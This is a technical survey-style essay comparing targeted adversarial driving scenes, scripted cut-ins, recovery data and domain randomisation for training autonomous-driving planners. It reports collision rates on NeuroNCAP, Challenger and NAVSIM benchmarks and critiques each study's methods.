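The scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, so perhaps the planner just needed many examples of cut-ins, whoever designed them. The untargeted attacks don't settle this, because their labels train the planner to carry on as if the attacker weren't there. Training on fifty scripted cut-ins with solved escapes would test it. If the scripted cut-ins worked as well, the search would still have been useful for identifying the weakness, but an engineer could write the training scenes by hand.

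The choice of training data mattered less for SparseDrive. Training on scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive cut its collision rate by 12.3 points to 15.7%, compared with a cut of 15.8 points from scenes aimed at SparseDrive itself. Seyam and colleagues did not train SparseDrive on scripts with solved escapes. If the better label helped it as much as it helped DiffusionDrive, either by the same 3.5 points or by the same proportion, these scripts would bring its rate to between 14% and 16%. The benefit of targeting would then be only 2 to 4 points for SparseDrive, compared with nearly 12 for DiffusionDrive.

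### Contrary results on the Challenger test

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a test as well as a way to make training scenes, and the ranking for DiffusionDrive looks quite different on that test. The test scenes are altered recordings from the validation part of nuScenes, which planners don't train on. In each recording, the program picks another vehicle at random and uses a diffusion model of human driving to propose paths for it. It scores paths higher if they stay on the road and come close to the test car without touching it. It then adds noise to the best paths, uses the model to remove the noise, and scores them again. The program discards any scene in which the test car's recorded path would no longer be safe.

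The test has 156 scenes. At each moment, the planner proposes a three-second path, and the test checks whether that path hits anything. Four planners with no special training had average collision rates of 0.1% to 0.3% on the original recordings and 1.0% to 7.1% on the altered ones. When Xu and colleagues redrew the original scenes with their video generator, the rates stayed below 0.4%, so the attackers caused most of the increase.

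Seyam and colleagues ran their trained planners on this test. For DiffusionDrive, all three other sources of training scenes did better than targeted attacks:

| Extra training scenes | NeuroNCAP, collision rate | Challenger, collision rate | Challenger, position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 1.67% | 2.37 m |
| Recovery data | 34.7% | 0.86% | 1.53 m |
| Scripted, CEM-Diffusion label | 34.3% | 0.78% | 1.38 m |
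| Untargeted attacks | 38.8% | 0.63% | 1.22 m |
| Scripted, solved escape | 30.8% | 1.00% | 1.75 m |
| Targeted, solved escape | 19.2% | 1.02% | 1.98 m |

Seyam and colleagues attribute the larger position error to Challenger's recorded path, which doesn't react to the attacker. They note that the untargeted attacks gave the best Challenger results but no improvement on NeuroNCAP. They conclude that Challenger's open-loop measures don't track closed-loop safety for these planners.

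This explanation works well for the position error. It also applies to collisions, because Xu and colleagues kept only scenes in which the recorded path is safe. A planner can therefore avoid every collision in the test by following that path and ignoring the attacker, which is the behaviour that untargeted attacks teach. Swerving has no benefit and may bring the planner's vehicle close to another one.

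In the runs with different labels, DiffusionDrive's Challenger collision rate rose from 0.78% to 1.00% when scripted scenes had solved escapes. This was almost the same as the 1.02% with targeted scenes, which also suggests that the worse Challenger result comes from teaching the planner to keep well clear of attackers rather than from aiming the attacks at it.

Familiarity with the video generator probably matters too. Recovery data roughly halved DiffusionDrive's Challenger collision rate even though it contained no attackers. Challenger uses the same generator as all the training scenes, so the planning head may have adapted to the features that perception extracts from generated video. NeuroNCAP uses a different renderer, so this adaptation would help less there.

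Still, the Challenger result may reveal a real fault, because a car that swerves away from every close pass could cause crashes. The slight fall in collisions on ordinary nuScenes recordings suggests that the planner doesn't overreact all the time, but those recordings contain few near misses. A closed-loop version of Challenger would show whether the extra swerving is harmful. SparseDrive showed no increase in Challenger collisions, with a rate of 0.86% for targeted attacks and 0.87% to 0.94% for the other sources.

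The comparison uses only two planners, one closed-loop simulator and scenes with a single attacking vehicle. The number of planners is perhaps the most serious limit, because targeting matters more for one than for the other, and a third might resemble either.

### Collision courses made from ordinary recordings

Scripts can also adapt to each scene. *CriticalScenes*, from a team at Delft University of Technology, places conflicts at chosen points on the test car's recorded path. Another vehicle approaches the chosen point from the side or from ahead, timed to arrive when the test car does. If no route exists for a moving vehicle, a stationary one can serve as the hazard.

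The path-planning algorithm Hybrid A* finds both the attacker's route and the label, a swerve that leaves the recorded path before the conflict and rejoins it afterwards. In some scenes, the label is to brake instead. The team made 1,060 attempts to generate scenarios from 53 reconstructed nuScenes scenes and accepted 188 after selection, automatic checks and visual inspection. They used 100 of these for training, mixed with 100 ordinary scenes.

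They then tested SparseDrive and UniAD on NeuroNCAP, with 2,000 runs for each version of a planner:

| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive before | 56.3% | 69.0% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive after | 19.7% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| UniAD before | 33.1% | 90.2% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD after | 23.1% | 94.0% | 78.4% | 65.2% |

NeuroNCAP was a new simulator for these planners, because it reconstructs streets with different software from that used to render the training scenes. In closed-loop driving there, SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half, but UniAD's barely changed, even though UniAD had learned to imitate the intended responses well. On 20 new scenes from the generator used for training, its position error three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres.

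SparseDrive chooses its path from a fixed set, and the team had added nine evasive paths to the original 18. The team suggests that the new paths may have helped SparseDrive learn more than UniAD, but did not test this. On their own, before any training on the new scenes, the added paths raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%.

The SparseDrive figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The team trained for five passes through the data but kept the version from the second because it had the best closed-loop performance, apparently on the same benchmark they used for the final result. They also did not compare their scenes with scripted hazards, recovery data or further training on ordinary driving alone.

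We can compare results within each study, but we can't compare SparseDrive's 46% reduction with its reductions of 56% from targeted attacks and 36% from scripts in the study by Seyam and colleagues. The unmodified planner crashed in 52.7% of runs in one study and 28.0% in the other. Its average position error on ordinary nuScenes driving was 0.61 metres in both, so the teams probably used the same released model but ran NeuroNCAP differently. The planner's weak points also differed, as it hit more than half the stationary vehicles in the Delft tests but scored 4.94 out of 5 on them in the other study.

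Both studies nevertheless suggest that SparseDrive can learn a good deal from collision scenes that were not designed to target it. These untargeted scenes also take less computing to make. The Delft team estimates about 19.5 minutes of processing per accepted scenario, including a share of the reconstruction, compared with about two GPU hours for each targeted scene. An engineer working with SparseDrive might reasonably start with untargeted scenes and run a targeted search only if the model still crashes too often.

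### Recovery data on a much larger scale

Seyam and colleagues based their recovery data on *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method designed to produce thousands of times as many scenes as they used. *SimScale* started with about 100,000 recorded driving situations. Its program sends the test car along a different path for a few seconds, ending up to 20 metres ahead of or behind its recorded position and up to 2 metres to either side. Other vehicles respond according to a standard traffic model. The program then draws what the cameras would see and adds a label showing how to continue from the new position.

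The team tried two kinds of label. For recovery labels, the program searches about 103,000 human-driven paths for one that leads back to where the recorded driver ended up. For planner labels, a rule-based planner with access to exact positions chooses the best way forward, which need not return to the recorded path. The team produced 147,000 scenes with recovery labels and 237,000 with planner labels. Both sets are hand-designed augmentation, because people set the displacement ranges and the method doesn't look for a planner's weaknesses.

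Tian and colleagues trained several planners from scratch on the real and simulated scenes together. They tested them on navhard, a benchmark from the second version of NAVSIM. It combines 244 difficult real situations with 4,164 synthetic ones that stand in for what might happen next. The score combines collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and higher is better:

| Planner | Real data only | With recovery data | With planner labels |
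|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

Recovery data helped every planner. It also raised scores by 0.5 to 2.1 points on navtest, a set of 12,146 ordinary real situations, so the gain is not limited to synthetic images. Navtest and navhard both test planners on new scenes, but neither uses a wholly new simulator. Navtest uses real recordings, and navhard's synthetic images come from the same type of rendering as the training scenes.

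Seyam and colleagues showed that recovery data is a poor choice for someone who can add only 50 scenes and wants to prevent collisions with attackers. We can infer very little from their experiment about how a planner trained on the full set of 147,000 recovery scenes would do on NeuroNCAP, because that set covers nearly 3,000 times as many ways for a car to be out of place.

However, the *SimScale* results give some reason to doubt that more recovery data would close the gap. As Tian and colleagues added scenes, scores with recovery data levelled off earlier and lower than scores with planner labels, and sometimes began to fall. They attribute this to flaws in the generated images, which accumulate as the simulated share grows, and to a lack of variety. Every recovery path leads back to the same recorded drive, whereas planner labels allow the car to continue in more ways.

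Results were also better when other vehicles reacted to the test car. With planner-based simulation and training on scores alone, the larger GTRS-Dense model scored 46.7 on navhard with 120,000 reactive scenes and 45.6 with 141,000 non-reactive ones. This further suggests that the number of scenes is a poor measure of their value.

Targeted search would be hard to scale to 147,000 scenes. At 0.6 GPU hours per scene, the search would take about 88,000 GPU hours before any rendering, and it would target only one planner. Tian and colleagues used the same scenes for all their planners.

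The two kinds of data could also work together. Tian and colleagues trained three copies of GTRS-Dense, one with recovery labels, one with planner labels and one only with scores from the simulated scenes. Averaging the predictions of the three larger models gave a navhard score of 50.9, compared with 48.0 for the best single model, so the copies had evidently learned somewhat different things. Nobody in these studies trained a planner on large-scale recovery data and then added a small set of targeted attacks, which would show whether targeting still helps after broad training.

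### Random environments

None of these experiments included plain domain randomisation. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, did compare a search with training on random environments, for tasks from driving to power grids. Their method alternates between finding failures and repairing the policy. It draws each environment φ, such as the movements of other cars, with a probability proportional to

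$$p_0(\phi)\,e^{-\tau\,[J^*-J(\theta,\phi)]_+}$$

Here p₀ is how likely the environment is to begin with, J is the cost when a policy with parameters θ drives in it, and J* is the cost threshold for failure. In the simpler version that Dawson and colleagues use for their theory, the bracket is how far the cost falls below J*, or zero if the policy fails.

Suppose J* is 10 and τ is 1:

| Environment | Initial probability p₀ | Cost | Relative weight |
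|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.9 | 5 | 0.006 |
| Car ahead brakes sharply | 0.02 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Two cars swerve at once | 0.001 | 12 | 0.001 |

A search for the highest cost would always pick the two swerving cars. RADIUM picks the braking car twenty times as often as the swerving cars, because both cases are failures and braking is more common. The factor τ starts near 0, where the environments come from p₀ alone, and rises almost to 1, so training begins as domain randomisation and gradually concentrates on failures.

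Repair works similarly. The algorithm favours policies that have a low cost in the current failures and stay close to the original policy. One version follows gradients through a simulator and renderer that the team wrote for the purpose, while the other uses random steps and works with ordinary simulators.

The comparison with random environments differs between tasks with and without cameras. In the tasks without cameras, which involve teams of searching robots, formations of drones and power networks, the gradient version of RADIUM had lower failure rates and costs than a baseline trained on a fixed set of random environments. The baseline may have been weak, because domain randomisation normally draws new environments throughout training. The fixed set may also have contained only 5 or 10 environments, since all methods shared the same settings and these include populations of that size.

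The tasks with cameras in the loop were driving, drone flight and grasping, and they had no separate random baseline. The starting policies had already trained with domain randomisation, and Dawson and colleagues state that more random training could not improve them, so they compared the repaired policies with the starting ones. Both versions of RADIUM achieved low failure rates, but the repaired policies had also trained for longer, and the published comparison includes no run in which a starting policy got the same extra training in new random environments.

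For each task, the 1,000 test environments were new samples from p₀, the same distribution used for random training, which should suit a policy trained by domain randomisation. RADIUM's success on them suggests that random draws include too few of the rare cases that cause failures, even within the ranges an engineer has chosen.

Dawson and colleagues also tested a camera-guided policy on a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to overtake two others. Repair cut the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in simulation, and from 5 in 20 trials to 1 in 20 on the physical car. This is the only driving comparison here that goes beyond simulation and recorded data, but a difference of four failures could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.18). In the simulated overtaking task, the repaired policy was less aggressive and avoided the risky manoeuvre, so some of the improvement may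 come from overtaking less often.

A study of robot manipulation provides a more direct comparison with randomisation. *Fail2Progress* (2025) describes a way to generate training data aimed at a robot's failures. The baseline used the same model architecture but varied the objects and surroundings at random while keeping the robot's actions fixed. In 100 trials for each method and number of objects, the success rates were:

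| Training data | 3 objects | 5 objects | 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at failures | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| Random variation | 59% | 49% | 36% |

The gap grows from 31 to 46 points as the number of objects increases. We would expect this if only certain arrangements cause failures, because more objects allow more arrangements and a random draw is less likely to produce one that causes a failure. But aiming data at failures differs from searching for high planning cost, so these results support choosing difficult cases more than any particular way of finding them.
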